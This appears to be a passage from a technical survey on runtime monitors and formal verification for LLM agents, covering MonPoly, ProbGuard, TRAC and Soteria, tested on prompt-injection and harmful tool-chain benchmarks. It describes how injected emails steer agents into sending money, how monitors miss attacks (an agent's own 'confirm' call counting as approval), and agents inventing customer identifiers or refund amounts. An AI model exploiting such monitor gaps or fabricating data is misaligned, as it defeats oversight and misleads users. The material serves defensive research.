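MonPoly can also add up amounts, which it must do to check a limit on total spending. In an example by Basin and colleagues, nobody may withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and another $6,000 on day 30, and MonPoly reports her name and the total of $12,000. MonPoly works with sets, in which identical entries count once, so a naive formula would count Alice's two equal withdrawals as one and miss the violation. The published formula prevents this by including each event's position in the log.

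Rules can also refer to the future if they set a deadline, since the deadline makes them safety properties. For example, if a rule requires a manager to approve every published report within six days, MonPoly gives its verdict once the six days are over.

### From tool calls to a verdict

Most of the recordings came from two collections of attacks. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions, such as a request to send the attacker money, in an email or other data that the agent reads. STAC consists of 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful action.

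Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action: destroying data, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing settings and controlling devices. A program sorts the tool calls into these kinds by searching each tool's name for words such as "delete" or "transfer". It counts a call as an approval if the tool's name contains a word such as "confirm".

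From STAC's chain 0, the program produces a single event:

```
@0 export(0)
```

The number after @ is a position in the log, and the number in brackets identifies the chain. MonPoly raises an alarm because the agent sent data out and the chain contains no approval.

Chain 395 has four calls: `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The first two only read data, so the program drops them and keeps the rest:

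```
@309 approval(395)
@310 destructive(395)
```

The approval comes before the deletion, so MonPoly raises no alarm. But STAC contains only attacks, so MonPoly missed one here. The "approval" was a tool call by the agent, not a message from a user, and Agent-C's retail rules have the same weakness. The rule is also looser than the formula above because its variable stands for the whole chain, not for an object, so any approval in a chain permits every later risky action in it.

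### How many attacks the rules caught

MonPoly flagged the final harmful action in 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%). For AgentDojo, the main results come from runs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. MonPoly flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). Across the 22 models with recordings, detection rates ranged from 48% to 92% and false alarm rates from 17% to 35%.

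The averages for GPT-4o hide large differences between AgentDojo's four settings:

| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, both attackers and ordinary customers want the agent to move money, so a rule that flags transfers flags nearly everyone. The false-alarm rate of 79.2% comes from only 24 harmless runs, 19 of which raised an alarm, but no plausible correction for the small sample would make the rate acceptable to a bank.

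Two other monitors flagged the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly. One of them, VeriMon, has a machine-checked proof that its algorithm is correct. This agreement is strong evidence that MonPoly applied the formulas correctly. But all three monitors read the same list of events, so comparing their results can't show whether the program sorted the tools correctly.

The sorting went wrong at first. One of the words for approvals was "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack". Whenever an agent called `invite_user_to_slack`, the program recorded an approval, which suppressed every later alarm in that run. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. When the researchers also labelled 54 tools by hand, detection rose further to 79.9%, but false alarms rose to 43.9%, so more accurate sorting by itself doesn't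 make the rules more selective.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, MonPoly raised an alarm before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at the harmful call itself, which would still be in time for a system that checks calls before they run. The 52.4% may overstate how well the rules detect attacks early, because the rules also flag ordinary payments and emails. Some of the early alarms may therefore have concerned a legitimate step in the user's own task.

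All these figures come from replaying finished runs, most of them by models that are now old. A live agent might respond to a blocked payment by asking the user or trying another route, so a false alarm here means only that a blocking guard would have stepped in. Kekatos and colleagues did not measure how many harmless tasks would fail if the rules were enforced. They consider the five rules suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

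### Why the logic added little

None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo contains an approval, so the condition "approved earlier" is never true and the rule "no transfer without approval" becomes "no transfer". A list of forbidden words would therefore have given the same verdicts as the temporal formulas.

Approvals are missing from AgentDojo because the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so it cannot propose an action and wait for an answer. STAC's users send 2.6 messages per chain on average, but only 3 of the 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step.

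For comparison, the researchers searched 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, where the company's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a record. The search found the customer's permission before a change in 52.5% of the runs. About 89% of the runs contain a change, so this is roughly 59% of the runs with one. In the rest, either the agent skipped the confirmation or the search failed to recognise it. The permissions come from the customer's messages, so a monitor that used them would not have to rely on the agent's claim that the customer agreed. However, τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many such a monitor would catch.

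The recordings also lack clock times, so the researchers wrote short logs of their own to test the time windows. In one, a user consents to a data export at hour 0, and the agent exports the data at hours 12 and 48. MonPoly flags only the second export, because the consent has expired by then. After the user consents again at hour 50, MonPoly does not flag an export at hour 60. This confirms that the formula works as intended, but it does not show that such violations are common or that the rule would catch real attacks.

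Some harm leaves no sign in the sequence of calls. On R-Judge, where much of the harm is bad advice, misinformation or leaked private data, the rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. In such cases, a person or a guard model has to judge the text.

### Rules that use payees and recipients

The recordings contain enough information for some better rules. For example, in two banking runs the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the lookup shows earlier payments to the same account. In the second, an email tells the agent to pay an account that appears nowhere except in that email. Both runs end with a call to `send_money`, and only the earlier steps show that the second payment is suspicious.

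Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that allows transfers only to known payees:

□ ∀p. (transfer(p) → ⧫ known_payee(p)).

A payee p counts as known if it appeared earlier as the sender or recipient in account data. A similar rule for the workspace setting flags an email to any address that no earlier tool result listed as a contact or participant. The table compares each rule with the general one it replaces, using GPT-4o's runs.

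| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any financial action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace: any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

(The 79.2% here is a detection rate for one rule. It matches the false alarm rate for all five rules in banking only by coincidence.)

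With the general banking rule, an alarm was 1.8 times as likely in a successful attack as in a harmless run. With the payee rule, it was 2.9 times as likely. The figures for harmless runs are based on small samples, since the drop from 44.0% to 24.0% is a drop from 11 runs to 6. False alarms also fell for 20 of the 22 models and rose for none, but the median reduction was 8 percentage points, well below GPT-4o's 20. (The researchers report a very small p-value for the improvement. That is less impressive than it looks, because a narrower rule can only remove alarms. The real question is how many attacks it gives up in exchange.)

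Narrowing the rules has helped only modestly so far. When both narrower rules replaced the general ones in the full set of five, the false alarm rate across all settings fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection stayed almost the same. Other rules still flagged many of the same harmless runs. The payee rule can't distinguish a new supplier from a thief, so a first payment to anyone needs an approval, and these recordings don't contain approvals.

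An attacker can falsify the record of where a value came from (its provenance), so a monitor should accept a value only if the trace links it to the source that supplied it.

### What a trace has to record

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event in a trace. The table groups the fields and, for each group, gives an example of a rule that would need it.

| Fields | Example of a rule |
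|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Consent expires after 24 hours. |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | Only the billing agent may issue refunds. |
| `object`, `recipient` | The agent may send a file only to the person the user named. |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | Account numbers must come from the bank's records, not from an email. |
| `approval_id` | Each approval covers one payment. |
| `session_id` | A trusted payee must have been known before this session began. |
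| `state_before`, `state_after` | The agent may cancel an order only while it is pending. |

The existing collections record the tool and the action and, in many runs, the object or the recipient. None records the timestamp, the approval and session identifiers, the two states or the trust domain. According to the researchers, the software that runs the agent has all of this at the time of the call and could save it with little overhead. The list has no separate field for amounts, which a monitor would need to check a spending limit like the one on Alice's withdrawals.

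General logging standards cover some of the twelve fields. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording more than the twelve fields, including memory operations and messages between agents. These additional records would help when an agent saves a false statement in one task and uses it in another weeks later.

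Better fields don't help if the agent never asks for approval. An `approval_id` field would have stayed empty in every AgentDojo run because the user had no opportunity to approve anything. A company that wants to enforce rules about approval has to design the conversation so that the agent proposes an action and waits for the user's approval.

*Maris* (Cui, Li et al., 2025) avoids the problem of missing data by building MonPoly into the software that runs the agents. The agents may send only structured messages with fixed fields, and the software adds the time. Before each action, the software adds the proposed event to the history and runs MonPoly on the updated history. If the action would break a rule, the software can block it, hide certain fields such as a phone number, or let it through with a warning.

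One of their rules lets a hospital's agent message patients about screening only if some agent has queried the patient database within the last hour. As published, the rule doesn't require the patients in the message to be the ones the query returned, so a query about one group of patients would permit messages to another. In small tests that the developers designed themselves, covering three applications with 20 tasks each, no attack succeeded and enforcement added about 5% to the running time.

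### What "earlier" means when several agents run at once

With a single agent, the order of events is clear. When several agents work at the same time and exchange messages, an agent can make a decision with no way of knowing about an event that has already happened.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a team of coding agents. One agent tests a patch, another checks its security, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The patch passes the required tests, and the committer receives this result. The test agent then runs a further check, which fails, but the committer decides to merge before the message about the failure arrives.

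A monitor that reads one combined log in order of time would find the failure before the merge and report a violation. In Causal Past Logic, "earlier" covers only events that could have influenced the decision, which are the agent's own past steps and whatever messages have told it, directly or through other agents. The committer's rule about tests is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

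@TestRunner refers to the test agent's latest state that the committer knows about, and S means "since". The tests must have passed at some point, and since then the status must not have been "failed" or "pending". The second condition is that the result must be for the version of the patch that the committer is about to merge, so nobody can change the patch after the tests and rely on the old result. In the example, both conditions hold and the committer may merge.

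The committer followed its rule, but the project now contains a faulty patch. Causal Past Logic determines what an agent could have known, which is the fair standard for judging its decision. A company that can't accept the faulty merge has to change the workflow, for example by making the committer wait until the test agent reports that all checks are finished.

To evaluate such rules, each agent keeps a count of the known events from every other agent. It attaches these counts and the latest known values of the rule's parts to every message. The recipient compares the counts with its own and copies whatever is newer. If two messages from the same agent arrive in the wrong order, the older one has lower counts, so it can't overwrite the newer information. The agents therefore need neither a central log nor synchronised clocks.

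Bollig proved that the value each agent calculates always matches the formula's definition, and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof covers a mathematical model of the monitor, not the Python program that implements it. For the code review, the monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to send messages, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The messages grow with the number of agents. In a test with a different formula, the added data rose from 1.1 kilobytes with two agents to 17 kilobytes with 32 agents.

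Bollig also had GPT-6 Astra write two workflows with such rules from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions gave the right results in the tests. In one attempt, the model first put "since" outside the part of the formula that refers to the other agent, so the rule would have searched the wrong agent's history for the test result. The model found the mistake through tests it had written.

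## Predicting a violation before it happens: ProbGuard and AgentGuard

Suppose a household robot must never leave a lit stove unattended for more than ten minutes. While it is cooking dinner, its owner asks it to fetch a parcel from the porch, and it leaves the kitchen with the stove on. The robot can break the rule just by staying away too long, so a monitor that checks each action has nothing to block when the violation happens. Forbidding the robot to leave the kitchen would prevent the violation, but it would also rule out short, harmless trips. The best time to intervene is while the robot is away and can still return in time or switch off the stove remotely.

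*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to introduce a monitor that estimates how likely a run is to stay safe and intervenes when the estimate falls too low. The monitor comes from the group behind AgentSpec, and an earlier version was called Pro2Guard.

### How ProbGuard estimates risk

An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones. The rest of the setup works as follows:

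1. Developers record runs of the agent, and a program counts how often each abstract state follows each other one. In the published example, 31 of the 184 steps from "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to "stove on, agent in kitchen", a probability of 16.85%.
2. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one.
3. PRISM, a program for analysing such models, calculates P_safe for each state. This is the probability that a run from that state never reaches an unsafe one.
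4. While the agent works, ProbGuard determines its current state and intervenes if P_safe is below a threshold θ. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

A short set of recordings may contain no accidents, which would make the estimated risk zero. ProbGuard therefore adds one imaginary observation to every transition that is possible in principle. With n_ij recorded steps from state i to state j, n_i steps from i in total and k_i possible next states, the probability becomes

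P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i).

If the robot left the lit stove eight times and came back each time, and three next states are possible, the chance of going straight to the unsafe state is 1/11, or about 9%.

ProbGuard can respond by ending the task or by adding an alert to the agent's prompt. The alert names the rule, the current state and the transition that makes a violation likely. The agent still chooses its next action, so it can ignore the alert.

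### A chain worked by hand

The following probabilities are invented. The robot starts in the kitchen with the stove off, and each run ends either safely ("Done") or with the stove left unattended for too long ("Unsafe").

| Current state | Next state and probability |
|---|---|
| Off: stove off, robot in kitchen | On 0.4, Done 0.6 |
| On: stove on, robot in kitchen | Away 0.4, Done 0.6 |
| Away: stove on, robot elsewhere | On 0.5, Unsafe 0.4, Done 0.1 |

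Let r be the probability of eventually reaching Unsafe. From Away, the robot gets there directly with probability 0.4, or it returns to the kitchen with probability 0.5 and faces the risk from On:

r(Away) = 0.4 + 0.5 · r(On)

r(On) = 0.4 · r(Away)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives r(Away) = 0.4 + 0.2 · r(Away), so r(Away) = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Then r(On) = 0.2 and r(Off) = 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. P_safe is 0.92 for Off, 0.8 for On and 0.5 for Away.

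Without a monitor, 8 runs in 100 end in a violation and 92 finish safely. Suppose an intervention switches off the stove and ends the task, since merely halting the robot on the porch would leave the stove burning. With θ = 0.7, ProbGuard intervenes when the robot leaves the lit stove, which happens in 16 runs. It prevents all 8 violations but also ends 8 runs that would have finished safely. With θ = 0.9, it intervenes as soon as the robot turns on the stove. That ends 40 runs, 32 of them harmless, and prevents no additional violations. The stricter threshold is worthwhile only if an intervention after the robot has left could come too late.

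### Results for household tasks

The household test used a GPT-4o-mini agent on simulated tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs of each task to learn a chain, then compared the two kinds of intervention.

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| End the task | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| End the task | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
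| End the task | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| End the task | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Alert the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

A survey by Dantas and colleagues cites a household study, ProbGuard, in which runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. This figure is the relative reduction in the rate of unsafe outcomes, which fell from 40.63% to 14.07% with the alert, so about one run in seven was still unsafe.

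Alerting the agent left about half as many violations as ending the task at θ = 0.3, with nearly the same completion rate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to correct itself, but that ability appears limited. Without a monitor, the violation and completion rates add up to 100%, so apparently every run ended in either a violation or a completed task. With alerts, about 38% of runs ended in neither. Violations fell by 27 percentage points, but completed tasks also fell by 12 points, so on balance the alerts turned unsafe runs into unfinished ones rather than successful ones.

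ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens than AgentSpec on average, but there are no violation rates for AgentSpec on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether prediction prevents more harm than written rules. ProbGuard also still needs an expert to define the unsafe states, and the code that derives the abstract states took about 200 lines of Python, although Wang and colleagues count the lack of handwritten rules as an advantage.

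Calculating a probability took 430 milliseconds on average. Because the chain doesn't change during use, ProbGuard can calculate all the probabilities in advance and look them up, which takes less than 50 milliseconds with up to 32 states.

### Early warnings and false alarms in driving

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on seven driving scenarios. Apollo, not a language model, drove the car, as in the AgentSpec tests. Several of the traffic rules set a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds when there is a yellow light and a stop line ahead. For each of these rules, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the chain and treats the state as unsafe if the countdown runs out.

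A warning came before every violation, but the warning times varied widely. The table shows these times alongside the false alarms on safe drives in six other scenarios.

| Threshold θ | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | Safe drives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that flags every safe drive. At θ = 0.3, which raised no false alarms, the warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios. The calculation takes about 0.1 seconds, and Wang and colleagues suggest running it every 0.5 to 1 second, so the car could crash between two checks.

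The ProbGuard paper reports that ProbGuard predicts violations earlier than REDriver, a tool that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule, but this depends on the settings. With ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 and REDriver at its strictest setting, ProbGuard warned earlier in two scenarios, REDriver warned earlier in three, and they tied in two. REDriver's false alarm rate at this setting isn't known, so neither tool has a clear lead.

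A threshold that works in one application can also be useless in another. The alerts worked well at 0.9 for household tasks, but even 0.5 was far too strict for driving.

### What the statistical guarantee covers

ProbGuard comes with a theorem about the accuracy of its estimates. If developers record enough runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|estimated P_safe − true P_safe| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate from the recordings is within 10 percentage points of the true value. In one published example, the estimate is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9. The true value could then be from 0.76 to 0.96, so ProbGuard might intervene even if the true value is above the threshold.

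Even a perfect risk estimate doesn't guarantee that a particular run is safe. A monitor with θ = 0.9 lets an agent continue when the risk of a violation is 8%, whereas Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its formal rules.

The published results don't have this guarantee, because the chains come from only 30 runs each. The researchers calculated that the household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. They used so few to test whether the monitor is useful with little data. If 24 out of 30 runs end safely, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 63% to 90%.

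For driving, the full guarantee would take an impractical number of runs because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, and tiny errors in the remaining probabilities add up. A collision risk of 0.01% per step becomes 63% over 10,000 steps, while a risk of 0.02% becomes 86%. A weaker guarantee, which covers only the property the monitor checks, needs between 185 and 1,016 runs.

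The theorem applies only to the process that produced the recorded runs, no matter how many there are. If a company replaces the agent's model, the old chain may no longer describe the agent's behaviour, and ProbGuard doesn't update the chain during use. New tasks cause the same problem. Estimates from recordings of mostly quick meals could be far too optimistic for an agent that cooks stews. The alerts also change the agent's behaviour, so a chain learned without them may overstate the remaining risk after an alert.

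The choice of abstract states is a separate source of error. Suppose the robot returns in time from 90% of its trips to the porch but only 10% of its trips to help carry groceries. If the abstract state is "stove on, robot away" and both kinds of trip are equally common, the chain gives a 50% chance of returning in time. That is wrong for both kinds, and more recordings won't correct it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover an inadequate abstraction.

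### AgentGuard: learning while the agent works

In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes updating the model of the agent's behaviour while the agent runs. AgentGuard records each transition as it happens and learns a Markov decision process, which, unlike a Markov chain, separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result. For example, an agent may choose to run a test suite, and the tests may then pass, fail or time out. The program Storm periodically calculates probabilities from the latest model. If a probability crosses a limit, AgentGuard can alert a person or start an automatic response.

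The demonstration uses RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. A developer could use AgentGuard to estimate the agent's chance of success, the number of steps it still needs, or the probability that it will never write a fix. A very high expected number of steps could indicate that the agent is stuck in a loop.

The query proposed in Koohestani's example calculates the *maximum* probability of success, which assumes that the agent always makes the best choice, so the result is useful as an upper limit but too optimistic as a forecast. In the example, after forming a hypothesis, RepairAgent searches the code in 75% of cases and looks for similar function calls in the other 25%. If searching the code led to a fix 60% of the time and the alternative 20%, the actual chance of success would be 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 50%, but the query would give 60%.

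AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Koohestani shows that it can be connected to RepairAgent, but reports no measurements of prevented failures, false alarms or completed repairs. Developers have to define the states by hand, and reanalysing the whole model after updates could become slow for complex agents. Learning during use should help when an agent changes, but the first estimates after a change are based on little data.

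### Models label the events and logic checks the order

ProbGuard and AgentGuard both need a program that recognises the agent's current state. This is easy when the stove has a sensor, but harder when the only record is text. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC, a system in which a language model labels what happens at each step and a logic program reasons about the order of these events.

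One of their rules, for an agent in a text-based cooking game, allows it to take the knife only if it chops, slices or dices something within the next four steps. Once the model labels a step as "takes the knife", the logic program reduces the rule to "cut something within four steps". After a step without cutting, it becomes "within three steps". If the agent has cut nothing by the fourth step, the rule reduces to "false", and TRAC reports a violation at that step. As with RvLLM, a wrong label can still lead to a wrong verdict.

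Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language models that judged the complete logs directly. The logs came from the cooking game, simulated science experiments and a delivery task with 20 packages and 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. TRAC scored best at finding violations. With small models as labellers, it matched or beat the largest models as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs far more to run.

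The labels were about 98% correct for the science experiments but only 77% to 79% correct for the deliveries. For these, GPT-4.1 reached 78%, barely better than the smaller Qwen-7B at 77%. Giving the judges perfectly correct labels didn't reliably improve their verdicts, which suggests they struggled mainly with the order of events rather than with recognising them.

The comparison favours TRAC in one respect. The correct answers came from running the same logic program on perfect labels, while the judges read the rules in ordinary English. A judge would lose points for interpreting an ambiguous rule differently from the researchers' formula.

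### Where model judges lose track

Alamdari and colleagues isolated the problem of order by giving models long lists of random events, such as a red oval appearing next to a deer. The models had to decide whether each list satisfied a rule that one event occurred and another followed later. Half the lists did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy eventually fell close to chance. The strongest models stayed accurate with gaps of up to 1,000 steps and failed only with a much more complicated rule that allowed 16 alternative sequences of events. Accuracy also fell when the models had to check up to 20 rules at once or when each step contained more irrelevant details. Stating the rule more precisely, or adding its logical formula, didn't reliably help.

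This supports using logic when the procedure is complicated or the judge is a small, cheap model. It is weaker evidence against using a strong model to check a single simple rule, such as "no deletion before approval". The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without tools. A newer model that can write a short program to search the log might avoid the problem, though it would then be using a logic program too.

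### Sampling the agent's next steps

TRAC can also predict violations without a learned chain. Before the agent acts, the system has the model write several possible continuations, each three steps long, and checks them against the rules. If 4 out of 10 continuations contain a violation, the estimated risk is 40%. When the risk exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five alternative actions and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
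- It adds a reminder to the prompt that states what remains of the rule.
- It takes the next action from a copy of the model that has instructions to follow the rules but not to do the task.

With at least one of these methods, violations fell in every combination of model and environment, over 40 runs per setting. No single method was best everywhere, so developers would have to test them on their own agent. Alamdari and colleagues found no significant loss in task performance, which they measured by deliveries or progress towards the goal. But a moderate loss could easily go undetected in 40 runs, and progress towards the goal isn't the same as completing a task within the rules.

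Sampling works immediately with a new model, whereas ProbGuard first needs new recordings. But sampling doesn't look as far ahead, and three steps may be too few to predict that a robot will stay away from the stove for ten minutes. The sampled steps contain no new results from tools or the environment, so they can't show how the agent would react to an unexpected error message. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because with ten continuations of three steps, the model has to write 30 additional steps before each real one.

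## Proving a plan before it runs: Soteria

A monitor that blocks a forbidden action does not show the agent another way to finish the task. If the monitor stops an airline agent from canceling a ticket too early, the agent has to work out which check it skipped, and it may already have taken steps it can't undo. Soteria, a system from Princeton University and the software company Snowflake, has the agent write a complete plan first. A program verifier checks this plan against the rules, and the agent can return to the plan when the monitor blocks a call.

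### The "verifier tax"

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how agents fare after a checker blocks an action. The checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. Dantas and colleagues cite these figures.

The researchers ran the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks of τ-bench three times each, with two small open models. In one version, the agent called its tools directly. In another, the same model planned the next step, proposed a call, and then acted as a verifier with the policy rules in its prompt. If the verifier rejected the call, the agent could revise it. After three rejections in a row, the software let the last proposal through, which happened in only 28 runs. (A version whose verifier had general instructions instead of the policy gave similar results.)

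| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Safe success, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, so these results show that blocking failed to turn unsafe completions into safe ones, not that it destroyed safe work. The 94% applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, and the paper describes it variously as a share of proposals and a share of runs. It is also hard to reconcile with the table, where this model completed about as many retail tasks unsafely with the verifier as without it.

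Invented identifiers were the most common violation. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The test environment accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The verifier would probably have allowed the lookup too, since its published instructions were to approve every search for a customer's identity. Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result.

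The agents' failure to recover also looks less dramatic given how often they failed without a rejection. Runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded only 21.3% of the time, and runs with a rejection but no tool error did only slightly worse, at 18.7%. Tool errors were more harmful, and runs with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded only 7.7% of the time.

The safety labels are also somewhat doubtful. In one run the paper describes, GPT-OSS-20B tried to refund a ticket that was too old, accepted the verifier's objection and referred the customer to a person. The paper calls this a successful recovery, but its results list no safe successes for that model and verifier on the airline tasks. The audit may have been too strict, or the example may come from a different run.

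Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" for the extra conversation and computation, and their agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues use the term for the gap between blocked actions and safely completed tasks, and rate the certainty of that finding as very low. Agent-C's blocking, by contrast, doubled safe success on the retail tasks with a somewhat larger model. How much completed work is lost to enforcement therefore depends on how capable the agent is and on what it learns from a block.

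### Writing the rules and the plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of rules. A tool contract states what must be true of a single call's inputs (the precondition) and what the tool guarantees about its result (the postcondition). For example, a payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. A policy specification covers how calls relate to each other, such as which check has to come before a cancellation.

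A language model drafts both, using the company's policy and the tools' documentation. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and add missing rules. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for a mixed set of office and software tools.

For each task, the agent's planner writes a guarded transition system. This is a flowchart whose boxes are stages of the procedure and whose arrows are tool calls or decisions. A guard is a condition on an arrow, and the agent can follow the arrow only if the condition is true. Here is a published example for the request "Cancel reservation RES123", in shortened form:

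```
LOOKUP:       resv = Get-Resv(rid)             -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time)  -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                     -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                        -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)         -> DONE
```

The plan looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels only if it was within the last 24 hours. The airline also forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it, but the plan doesn't check for this.

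### Three checks in Dafny

Soteria translates the plan and the rules into Dafny, a program verifier that uses the SMT solver Z3. For every stage s, it builds a formula Σ(s) that describes everything known to be true when the agent reaches that stage. At DO_CANCEL, for instance, Σ includes hrs ≤ 24, because the agent can't get there otherwise. Dafny then checks three properties.

**Contracts.** Every call must satisfy its tool's precondition. If a call has the guard g and the precondition P, Dafny has to prove

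Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.

Suppose a plan charges a customer the difference between a new fare and an old one, and the payment tool requires a positive amount. The proof fails because the new fare could be lower. It succeeds once the planner adds a branch that charges the customer only if the difference is above zero.

**Progress.** The agent must never get stuck. Every stage has to be reachable, and at least one guard must be true wherever the plan branches:

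Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.

In the cancellation plan, "hrs ≤ 24" and "otherwise" cover every case. If the planner had written "hrs < 24" and "hrs > 24", the agent would have had no next step for a booking exactly 24 hours old. The proof would reveal this gap, which a few test runs could easily miss.

**Policy.** Every route through the plan must satisfy every policy specification. The rule about flown flights is

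∀c: Cancel-Resv. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true.

Every cancellation c must come after a call c′ to the tool No-Flown that returned "true" for the same reservation. (The symbol ≺ means "comes before".) Dafny keeps a list of the calls on each route. The list for the route to DONE contains a cancellation but no call to No-Flown, so the rule fails and Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool.

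The planner receives the name of the broken rule and tries again. Adding a call to No-Flown isn't enough, because the tool might return "false" and the plan would still cancel. The proof succeeds only if the plan also branches on the answer. Accounting for both answers is the main advantage over checking a single run, where the tool may happen to return "true" and the missing branch does no harm.

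The planner has eight retries in the main tests. If some rules remain unproven, Soteria uses the plan that came closest and warns the agent about those rules.

Long plans are hard to prove, so Soteria also has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. Dafny verifies each sub-plan once, and a larger plan can then call it like a tool. The larger plan's proof relies only on the sub-plan's contract. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, the planner got 65 of 68 plans fully proven with sub-plans and 38 of 60 without them.

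### Where a refund amount comes from

An agent can carry out all the right steps in the right order and still invent a number. It might look up a $320 reservation and then refund $450. A rule about the order of calls would allow this, so He and colleagues also include value-flow rules, which say where an argument has to come from:

∀c: Refund-Resv. ∃c′: Get-Resv. c′.result ⇝ c.amount ∧ c.rid = c′.rid.

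The arrow ⇝ means that the refund amount depends on the result of the lookup. To check this, Soteria keeps a set of source labels for every variable in the plan. After `resv = Get-Resv(rid)`, the variable `resv` has the label "Get-Resv.result". If the plan then sets `amount = resv.price`, the label passes to `amount`, and the refund satisfies the rule. If the plan sets `amount = 450`, `amount` has no labels, and Dafny rejects the plan.

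The rule only establishes that the amount depends on the lookup. A plan with `amount = resv.price + 100` would also pass, because `amount` still has the right label. The labels also identify the tool rather than the individual call, so if an agent looks up two reservations, a plan that refunds one at the other's price would apparently pass too. Where the correct amount is known, an equation such as `amount = resv.price` is a stronger rule.

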